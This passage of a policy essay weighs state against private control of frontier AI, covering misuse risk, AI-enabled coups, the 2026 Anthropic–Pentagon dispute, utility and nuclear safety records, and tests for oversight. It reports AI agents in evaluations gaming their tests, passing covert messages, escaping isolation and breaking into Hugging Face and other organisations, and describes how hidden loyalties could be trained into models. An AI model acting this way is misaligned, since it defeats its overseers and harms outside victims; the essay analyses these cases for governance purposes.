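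A leak could matter more than any of these. Suppose leaked weights would lead to one extra attack a year, as the open-weight model does in the table. If the annual chance of a leak were four percentage points higher under the state than under the lab, the extra 0.04 expected attacks a year would cancel the state's whole advantage. If the state were better at preventing leaks, its advantage would grow. An adviser should therefore put at least as much effort into comparing the two organisations' security as into counting their users.

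#### The open-weight model

The last row assumes that anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards. If the same 100 malicious people use it and 1% of them succeed, they carry out one attack a year regardless of who runs the leading lab. Moving that lab into a state programme then reduces attacks from 1.05 to 1.01 a year, or about 4%, compared with 80% when no such model exists.

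Even 4% may be too high, because the five people who got past the lab's safeguards are among the 100 who can use the open-weight model, so adding their 0.05 attacks counts them twice. If everyone who wanted to attack used the open-weight model, the private arrangement would lead to 1.0 attacks a year and the state arrangement to 1.01, because the state would still have its insiders.

State control could help indirectly by making American models harder to distil. If this made open-weight models less capable and reduced their contribution from 1.0 attacks a year to 0.9, it would prevent 0.1 attacks a year, more than twice the 0.04 prevented by closing the lab's own service. But a takeover could also lead to more attacks if people who can no longer use American models learn to run open-weight ones, where nobody filters their requests.

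Reducing this part of the risk requires dealing with whoever publishes model weights. The US government could restrict American releases whether private labs or the state led development, but it would need China's agreement to stop Chinese ones. It could also put barriers elsewhere, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, which works whichever model a would-be attacker uses.

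Open-weight models are about six months behind, so the two cases in the table occur one after the other. When a lab first develops a dangerous ability, no open-weight model has it, and the state's advantage is largest. Over six months, the lab's users would carry out 0.025 attacks on average and the state's staff 0.005, so state control would prevent 0.02 attacks before open-weight models caught up. The benefit would be much larger if the ability were much more dangerous or the gap were longer.

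A restricted release by a private lab can provide much of the same protection during those months if its limits hold. The delay is most useful if defenders get the model first, so they can repair software or prepare medical countermeasures before everyone else has the same ability.

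## Whether a company or a government is likelier to abuse its control

Restricting a dangerous model to a few people also gives those people power over everyone else. No public evidence shows that a president or chief executive has used frontier AI to take or keep power illegally, so the comparison depends on who could stop each of them from trying. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 is the best test of this so far.

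### How AI could help someone seize power

Anyone trying to seize power illegally normally needs thousands of people to cooperate. Soviet hardliners failed in August 1991 partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by letting a leader replace reluctant soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey. A leader who does not openly control the army might instead build a hidden loyalty into models that other people use, or keep the strongest AI hacking and planning abilities for a small group.

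To create a hidden loyalty, a developer would train a model to behave normally in nearly all situations but to favour one person in a few, such as a disputed election. Testers would see nothing wrong unless they happened to recreate one of those situations, and nobody can yet reliably work out a model's aims from its weights. If one team has a 30% chance of finding the loyalty, the chance that at least one of four independent teams finds it is 76%. The gain is smaller if all four use the same methods, because they will tend to miss the same things.

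### The case against a single state project

Forethought expects hidden loyalties to be easier to install in a merged project, since fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose them. The project would have no Western rival with similar abilities and no commercial need to sell its best models, so everyone outside it would have only weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president with limited time can supervise one project more closely than five. The same small group might then direct the AI, the police and the army.

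A government could limit the project's power by letting many companies adapt and sell the models, publishing the project's risk analyses, and banning it from lobbying or investing in the media. Forethought thinks such limits would be weaker than real competition, because the people in charge could reverse them, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses its customers. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good because it concentrates power.

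### The case against a company

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme possibility. If AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the first developer to build it might become powerful enough to govern the world in practice. Whoever decided what its systems obeyed would then hold political power, which corporate boards were not designed to exercise. A company's systems would by default follow its chief executive or its governance rules. Those rules give the final say to the board and large shareholders, who represent a small part of society and whom the chief executive might outwit or ignore.

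In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees may have been right, but the board could not enforce its most important decision even though it had full legal authority to make it.

A democratic government has a better claim to this power than a company does, because voters can remove it and democracies have long experience of restraining their rulers. Forethought would prefer a coalition of democratic governments to a single one, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. But it thinks a private company is the developer least likely to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government has far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. A company's lack of legitimacy is therefore most dangerous if its government reacts too slowly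 or is working with the company.

These two Forethought notes favour different leaders because they consider different situations. If several labs stay within weeks of each other, none can dominate the rest, and merging them would concentrate power. If one developer is going to pull far ahead anyway, it matters more who governs it. The leading American labs are close together for now, but that could change quickly if AI greatly accelerated its own development.

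### Two vetoes or one

Bostrom defends private development partly by arguing that when a company is under a government's authority, both have to favour a use of AI before it goes ahead, while a state project needs only the government's approval. He also points out that officials, like executives, sometimes misuse their positions for personal gain, so anyone who objects to companies for this reason has to show that companies are worse.

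The company and the government each have a veto that protects the public from the other, but neither veto helps if both want the same thing.

Suppose there is a 10% chance over ten years that a government tries to use frontier AI to escape democratic control, and that nobody inside a state project would stop it. If a private company led development instead and would give in to such a government 80% of the time, the risk falls to 8%. But if there is also a 5% chance that the company attempts something similar for itself, and the government would fail to stop one attempt in five, the total rises to about 9%. If the company gave in 90% of the time, the risk would be about 10% under either arrangement. The benefit of having a company that can refuse the government therefore depends on whether it can keep refusing under pressure.

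### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public record of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the agencies to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks by weapons that operate without human control.

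In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

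The Pentagon also made a case based on legitimacy: its leaders thought an elected president and his officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended this view for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a company may decline the government's business but creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception, an arrangement that an officer in battle would have good reason to object to.

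#### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to get Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to the military or as essential to it.

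Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The veto he describes is close to the second veto that Bostrom values.

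#### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the courts reached opposite results from the same facts.

| | California federal court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
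| Law | Section 3252, on buying national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | That of an "adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Effect | Blocks this designation and agencies' related measures | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from contractors' Pentagon work |

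In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. She noted that the Pentagon had earlier granted the company a Top Secret clearance while the same restrictions were in place. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

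The Washington judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they wrote that the question under the second law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude after delivery. The majority still found a risk because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered versions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

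This reasoning could weaken a defence against AI-enabled coups. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup. The Pentagon might also treat that training as a restriction that makes a model unreliable, and exclude the model.

#### The position in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and no decision had appeared by early December. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

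The Pentagon has been moving away from Claude without waiting for the courts. In September it was about to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 20 November, Michael said it was no longer using Claude for "war activities", as quoted in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

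### How much the company's veto achieved

Anthropic never agreed to the two disputed uses, so the Pentagon could not use Claude for them without breaking the company's terms. But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see the Pentagon's requests or shut down a model it had delivered. The military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran after its break with Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. That use may have been within the terms, but Anthropic would have had trouble finding out if it was not.

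Anthropic also could not stop the Pentagon from getting the same service elsewhere. Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

Labs can prevent a use entirely only if every capable lab refuses. If four labs could do the work and each independently had a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is 24%. So although having more labs makes it easier to expose a hidden loyalty, it also makes it harder to block a government. One lab's refusal mainly causes a delay, in this case about seven months from the break to the date by which the Pentagon planned to finish moving its classified work.

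Anthropic survived the pressure. It claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report. Investors might have been less willing to buy shares if Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic had remained in force. The ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which have military contracts and supply Anthropic with computing power.

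The government's veto worked much faster. Its June order took Fable 5 off the market at once, and the model did not return until officials agreed. So far, private leadership gives strong protection against misconduct by a company but weaker protection against misconduct by the government. A state project might give even less protection against the government, which could replace a director who refused an order.

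### Which safeguards would remain

Courts kept Anthropic in business, but they often defer to the government on defence. In April the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk while the case continued. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. The government also needed to win on only one of its two designations to keep Claude out of Pentagon work.

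A lawsuit can restrain officials even before a judgment. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Hegseth had publicly banned all business with Anthropic, but government lawyers told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers.

A state project would have no independent company to bring such a case. Citizens could sue, but they might be unable to prove that a secret system had affected them. The US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance in 2013 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications.

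Employees have more influence at a company than in a state programme. Thousands of Google workers protested in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. Those workers could threaten to leave for a competitor, but staff of a state project that merged the labs would have no domestic competitor to join. They could still resign, but they could go to prison for revealing classified information. As AI takes over more research, companies and governments will both need fewer employees, and those employees will have less influence.

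A legislature may have more control over a state project because it can refuse to fund it, as Congress partly did with the Genesis Mission. If the project were secret, however, most members might not know enough about it to object. A profitable company does not need annual funding from lawmakers, so they have to restrain it through legislation and hearings. In both cases, the legislature must be willing to use its powers. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and a former congressional investigator expects them to examine AI and drone policy, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

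The press depends on people willing to talk. Journalists reported the Pentagon dispute during the negotiations, and the lawsuits later made private emails public. But Michael's memorandum recommending the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for treating the company as a greater risk. A government that reacts this way to an outside supplier would probably allow even less criticism from inside its own project. Companies also silence staff with confidentiality agreements, but they can usually only sue someone who breaks one, while a government can prosecute.

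Outside groups can also help. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a former CIA director, other former security officials and Catholic theologians urged the appeals court to rehear the case. They could do so because the designation was public and Anthropic was free to contest it.

### Whom the public trusts

In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

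The three-point difference is too small to settle much, and the two questions were about different tasks. Someone can doubt that the government will write good rules and still prefer it to a company as the owner of a very powerful system. The survey also predates the disputes of 2026. To find out whom people want in charge, a pollster would have to ask directly who should decide how the most powerful AI systems are used. The possible answers should include companies, the national government, several governments together, an independent body and "nobody should build them".

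A leader whom the public trusts may still behave badly. Forethought cites a survey, not about AI, in which 64% of people across 24 countries said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an international AGI project, the figure was 31%. A government could therefore win wide support for taking over AI and then use AI to weaken the institutions that might remove that government.

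### Comparing real governments with real companies

People can reach either answer by comparing one side's ideals with the other side's record. A supporter of a state programme may compare an imagined accountable democracy with independent courts to a company whose chief executive ignores the board, while a supporter of private leadership may compare an imagined principled lab that refuses improper orders to the administration that punished Anthropic.

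Either companies or governments can seem likelier to abuse their control if a well-behaved example of one is compared with the average of the other. Suppose the risk of serious abuse over ten years is 1% under a well-behaved government and 20% under a badly behaved one, with a 25% chance of getting the bad one. The average risk is then 5.75%. If the risks for companies are 2% and 10%, with a 40% chance of getting a bad one, the average is 5.2%. The two averages are close, but the average company is about five times as dangerous as the well-behaved government, and the average government is almost three times as dangerous as the well-behaved company.

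The Anthropic dispute can mislead in the same way. Anthropic accepted heavy losses to keep its two restrictions, but the Pentagon had other suppliers willing to accept its terms. To judge how much protection a company's veto would give, an adviser should therefore study the lab most likely to get the government's work, which may be the one least likely to refuse the government's demands.

A state programme would probably outlast the government that set it up, so its supporters should consider how it would work under the politicians they trust least. A company can change just as much under a new chief executive or large shareholder, and the public has no vote on either.

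## How companies and governments have handled dangerous technologies

Companies and governments have both run power stations, waterworks, reactors and weapons plants, so researchers can compare their safety records. But the effect of ownership is hard to separate from the effect of oversight, because governments often inspect their own sites less strictly than those run by companies.

### Rule-breaking at public and private utilities

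*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares American facilities that do the same work under the same laws. It covers air pollution from 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and drinking water from 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

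They used regressions to estimate how public and private facilities differed after allowing for state, year, earlier violations, facility size and local conditions such as poverty.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules during the year | About 9% more likely |
| Being a high-priority air violator | About 20% more likely |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more |
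| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more |
| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely, possibly by chance |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms; the 9% difference, for example, is about one percentage point. Failures to test and report are probably the best guide to how well each kind of owner manages a utility, because polluted source water can cause a health violation even at a well-run one.

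Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by how hard it is for companies and public bodies to follow the rules, and what happens to them if they don't. A company can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise the money. A fine on a public utility falls on the same residents the rule protects. A regulator can threaten to put a company out of business, but can't realistically threaten to shut down the US Navy. Public bodies can also ask lawmakers to exempt them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over its Tellico Dam and then got Congress to let it finish the dam.

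Lenient enforcement can also make public facilities look better than they are. Suppose 110 of 1,000 private plants and 120 of 1,000 public plants break the rules. If regulators fine 25% of the private offenders and 20% of the public ones, they fine about 28 private plants and 24 public ones. Anyone who counted fines would conclude that the public plants were safer.

The results are less clear for other industries. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, they found no statistically significant difference between public and private owners. Most of the public facilities belonged to towns and counties, and only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal. A national AI project would have more money than a town waterworks, so it could follow rules more easily, but it would also be harder to punish because it would have more powerful political supporters. Konisky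 warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

### Reactors that changed hands

American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors, which provided another test of whether profit makes owners careless. The utilities had charged regulated prices, but the buyers had to sell electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared that the buyers would spend less on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same years, to remove trends common to both groups.

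The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions than the unsold ones, and their workers received less radiation. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. In a later summary, Hausman adds that the sold reactors produced much more electricity. If a reactor's output rises from 80% to 90% of its capacity and it still has one incident a year, incidents per unit of electricity fall by 11%.

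Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is very profitable while it runs, so an owner selling power at market prices loses a lot if an accident or the regulator shuts it down. A utility with regulated prices could pass many costs on to its customers, so it had less reason to avoid a shutdown. The argument holds only if a regulator can close unsafe plants, and it may not hold for a plant that is about to close anyway.

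Nuclear reactor owners don't have enough incentive to prevent a disaster, because the law limits how much they would have to pay for one. Reactor makers refused to build without such a limit in the late 1950s, according to Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered problems with the methods and data. They found a much smaller improvement, and for emergency shutdowns it was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a published comment. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their result doesn't support the fear that the new owners would make the reactors more dangerous. But neither study can measure meltdown risk directly, so both rely on the assumption that it rises and falls with smaller incidents.

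These sales are only indirect evidence about state ownership. The sellers were investor-owned companies (*Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, 2019), and the unsold plants belonged to a mix of private and government utilities (Benson, *Unbundling the Atom*, 2019). Hausman therefore tested whether stronger profit motives made owners, most of them private, less careful under a strict regulator.

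Closer oversight also seems to make nuclear plants safer. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that American plants farther from the regulator's regional office had more safety incidents and staff less trained for emergencies, even though inspectors work at the plants every day. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) links longer licensing reviews to fewer reported incidents. Remote plants may differ in other ways, such as finding it harder to recruit, so distance may not be the whole cause.

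### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954, the US Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, to encourage private nuclear power and also regulate its safety. An AEC inspector who delayed a reactor was therefore holding back the agency's own programme. The main outside check was a joint committee of Congress, whose leading members were mostly enthusiastic about nuclear power.

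In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published a study estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. A mid-1960s update for larger reactors put the figure as high as 45,000. The AEC kept the update from the public until 1973, when it released the papers under threat of a lawsuit.

The AEC also tested nuclear weapons in the open air in Nevada and assured people living nearby that they were in no danger. The people most exposed had to rely on the agency conducting the tests for information about the danger. Meyers (2021) compared death rates in counties that received different amounts of fallout from the tests of 1951–58 and concluded that the harm extended to areas thousands of miles away.

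Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. According to *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell, 1992), one new agency took over development and later became part of the Department of Energy, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety. The split did not immediately produce a strong regulator. The NRC inherited much of its system from the AEC's regulatory division, according to *Nuclear Power Regulation*, and Rothwell writes that a changing industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed the NRC's staff. The worst accident was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a private plant, in 1979.

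After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Wolak and Taylor count its monitoring among the reasons for the industry's relative success in managing risk. One serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so each operator had a reason to care how carefully the others worked.

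A private operator can benefit from a regulator with a conflict of interest too. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company, a private utility, admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years. This came out because an inspector who had worked at its plants for General Electric told the authorities. Japan set up a separate regulator only after the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

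### The weapons plant at Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. The federal government owned the plant, and private contractors ran it, first Dow Chemical and later Rockwell. For most of that time, the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors inspected the plant themselves. Secrecy kept other inspectors out, and officials argued that the law on hazardous waste did not cover such sites.

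After a large fire in 1969, independent scientists tested soil outside the plant's fence and found plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission then acknowledged that much of it had come from waste drums that had leaked for years. People living downwind learned of the leak because chemists can find traces of plutonium without permission to enter the plant.

State and federal environmental officials gained some access in the 1980s, but the decisive information came from employees. After their tips, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant in June 1989. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals at the company or the Department of Energy.

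Rockwell's only customer was the government, which wanted plutonium cores, so the company could not lose customers over its safety record. The government was also supposed to check Rockwell's work, but it depended on the company. An AI lab that became a contractor for one secret government programme would be in a similar position, even though it would still be a private company.

The Department of Energy still sets many of the rules for its own nuclear sites, so it can relax them. Mother Jones' *As Nuclear Reactors Proliferate, Trump Is Scaling Back Rules That Protect Workers* (2026) reports that the government is dropping a principle that made operators keep radiation doses well below the legal limit. The limit remains, but workers could receive up to five times as much radiation as before.

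### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty gave foreign inspectors no right to visit. The Soviet press and courts could not challenge the military, and local doctors treated the victims without knowing where the disease had come from.

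The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, while some Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party leader at the time of the outbreak, admitted the military was responsible.

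A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The preserved tissue showed that they had inhaled the spores. A former Soviet official later said that workers had failed to replace an air filter, but nobody has confirmed this independently.

The delay was dishonest, and it was dangerous because doctors who know that patients have inhaled anthrax can choose better treatment and warn others who may have been exposed. Nobody outside the military could check whether the laboratory had fixed the fault.

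Like the 2001 anthrax letters, Rocky Flats and Sverdlovsk show how state custody can fail, but not how often.

### AI agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and intended them to work without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models used a shared software store to leave each other messages and reach the internet, then broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

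The agents were looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have made further cheating more likely. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

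Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security problem on 5 July did not know the agents had a message board. They rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face three days later.

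Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company announced on 21 July that it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

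Besides pausing some training, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model most responsible, isolated its test environments more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning. It also asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate, but only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warning in late May fell outside that period, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of it.

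Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The company had set up the tests incorrectly, so the models could reach real systems. A malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later halted cyber tests by outside evaluators.

The table compares these cases with the older ones.

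| Case | Who could inspect beforehand | How the facts came out | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC accident study | The AEC and a friendly congressional committee | Threat of a lawsuit | About 8 years |
| Plutonium around Rocky Flats | Mainly the AEC | Independent soil tests | About 10 years |
| Sverdlovsk | The Soviet military | Hidden medical evidence and a new government | 13 years |
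| Hugging Face | OpenAI | The victim's disclosure, then OpenAI's | 10 days after the break-in, 8 weeks after agents first reached the internet |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic | The company's disclosure | Up to 4 months |

The two AI companies told the public far sooner than the older state programmes did. But OpenAI could not count on complete secrecy, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack and might have traced it. The table also leaves out any incident that a lab has kept secret.

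### Why an open record can look worse than a secret one

The number of incidents that reach the public is

actual incidents × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

Suppose a company has 10 incidents, detects 80% of them and discloses 90% of those. The public hears of about seven. A secret programme has 30 incidents, detects half and discloses 5% of those, so the public hears of one at most. The secret programme looks about ten times safer, though it had three times as many incidents.

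Closer monitoring can lead a plant to report more incidents even when it is no more dangerous than before. French nuclear reactors are a useful example because the state has always owned all or most of their operator, EDF, while a separate regulator and local commissions monitor the plants. *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, 2020) found that more local monitoring made the plants report incidents more faithfully but had little or no direct effect on safety.

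A fall in reported incidents is also ambiguous, because safer plants have fewer incidents to report but more honest plants report a larger share of them. In earlier work, Bizet estimated that an extra €30,000 a year for a local commission could be associated with about one fewer reported incident per reactor, from an average of 13. That change mixes both effects. EDF's reports also show that a state owner need not be secretive if others can check its work.

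Silence is reassuring only if an accident would probably have become public. Someone might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a programme had a serious accident last year, and then hear nothing. If the public had a 90% chance of hearing about any accident, that estimate should fall to about 9%, but if the chance was only 5%, it should fall to about 49%. Silence from a secret AI programme would therefore be almost no evidence that it had avoided accidents, and it would not be evidence of a cover-up.

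A fair comparison of a company with a secret state programme needs one inspector who has the same access to both and looks for the same kinds of incident in each. Without such an inspector, it is better to count only incidents that are hard for either to hide, such as deaths or break-ins at outside organisations. Even break-ins may be difficult to attribute, because an attack by a government's escaped AI agent could look like ordinary spying.

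Punishing every disclosure also makes companies less honest in their future records. If admitting an incident costs a company $50 million and hiding it carries a 20% chance of discovery, the total cost of getting caught has to exceed $250 million before disclosure is cheaper. A government can raise the penalty for hiding incidents, reduce the cost of reporting them, or make discovery more likely by protecting employees who report. Those employees would be especially important in a secret programme, as they were at Rocky Flats.

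### Where the comparison with reactors and laboratories fails

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face kept finding new routes after OpenAI had blocked old ones, and they shared what they found with each other. Nuclear material does not search for ways around its containment, so a barrier that has held for a year is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for plutonium, particularly if the next model is better at finding flaws.

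Reactors also change slowly. Many run for 40 years or more on much the same design, which gives researchers thousands of reactor-years of comparable data. AI labs release new models every few months, so a lab's incident rate last year may be a poor guide to the model it is testing now. Water utility inspectors can check for known contaminants against fixed limits, but no equally settled standard exists for the safety of AI agents.

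Hausman's argument about profit applies poorly to AI labs. A reactor's owner loses income as soon as an incident stops the plant, but OpenAI reported that the July events had not affected its products' availability or its customers' data. The accident's immediate commercial cost was therefore small, although the pauses and damage to OpenAI's reputation did the company some harm later. An AI lab has less reason than a reactor operator to prevent an accident that harms only outsiders, unless a regulator can stop its work.

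Physical materials also leave evidence that their owners do not control. Outsiders found plutonium in the soil at Rocky Flats, and the victims at Sverdlovsk lived and worked downwind. An AI agent's actions may leave records only on the computers of its developer and the organisation it enters. If the agent stays inside the developer's systems, outsiders have nothing to test without the developer's own records. A secret state programme could refuse to share those records more easily than a company that courts can order to release them.

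## Finding out which oversight is in force

Outsiders can obtain a developer's records and act on them only if its oversight regime allows it. Announcements don't reliably show what a regime allows. Without breaking any law, a lab could have ignored four measures announced between June and November 2026: an order on AI signed by President Trump, an accord six companies signed with him, a safety bill introduced in Congress, and California's plan for emergency shutdowns.

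### Four tests

An adviser can ask the same questions about any developer, public or private:

1. Access: can the overseer see inside, including unreleased models, training records and incident logs?
2. Stopping power: can it halt a release or a training run without the developer's consent?
3. Independence: is it free of the developer, or could the developer choose it, pay it or dismiss it? Do both answer to the same boss?
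4. Record: has it acted when that was costly to itself or to someone powerful?

Oversight works only if the overseer notices a problem, has the power to stop it and is willing to use that power, so the chance that it works is the product of those three chances. If they are 80%, 90% and 50%, the overseer stops a dangerous training run 36% of the time, compared with their average of 73%. Access that let the overseer notice every problem would raise the result only to 45%, while raising willingness to 80% would bring it to 58%.

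Willingness is the hardest of these to observe, so a regulator's record matters. Suppose an adviser gives even odds that a regulator is willing to act, and expects a willing regulator to act publicly after 60% of serious incidents and an unwilling one after 5%. If three serious incidents pass without public action, the chance that the regulator is willing drops to about 7%. If there have been no incidents, it stays at 50%, because the regulator has had no occasion to act. An unused power may still deter people, but the adviser should not give it as much weight as one that has been used.

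A signed pledge deserves even less credit, because it is evidence of what a developer intends, and the developer can change its mind, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its promise to pause. A pledge becomes oversight only when someone else can detect a breach and impose serious consequences for it.

### Washington and the American labs

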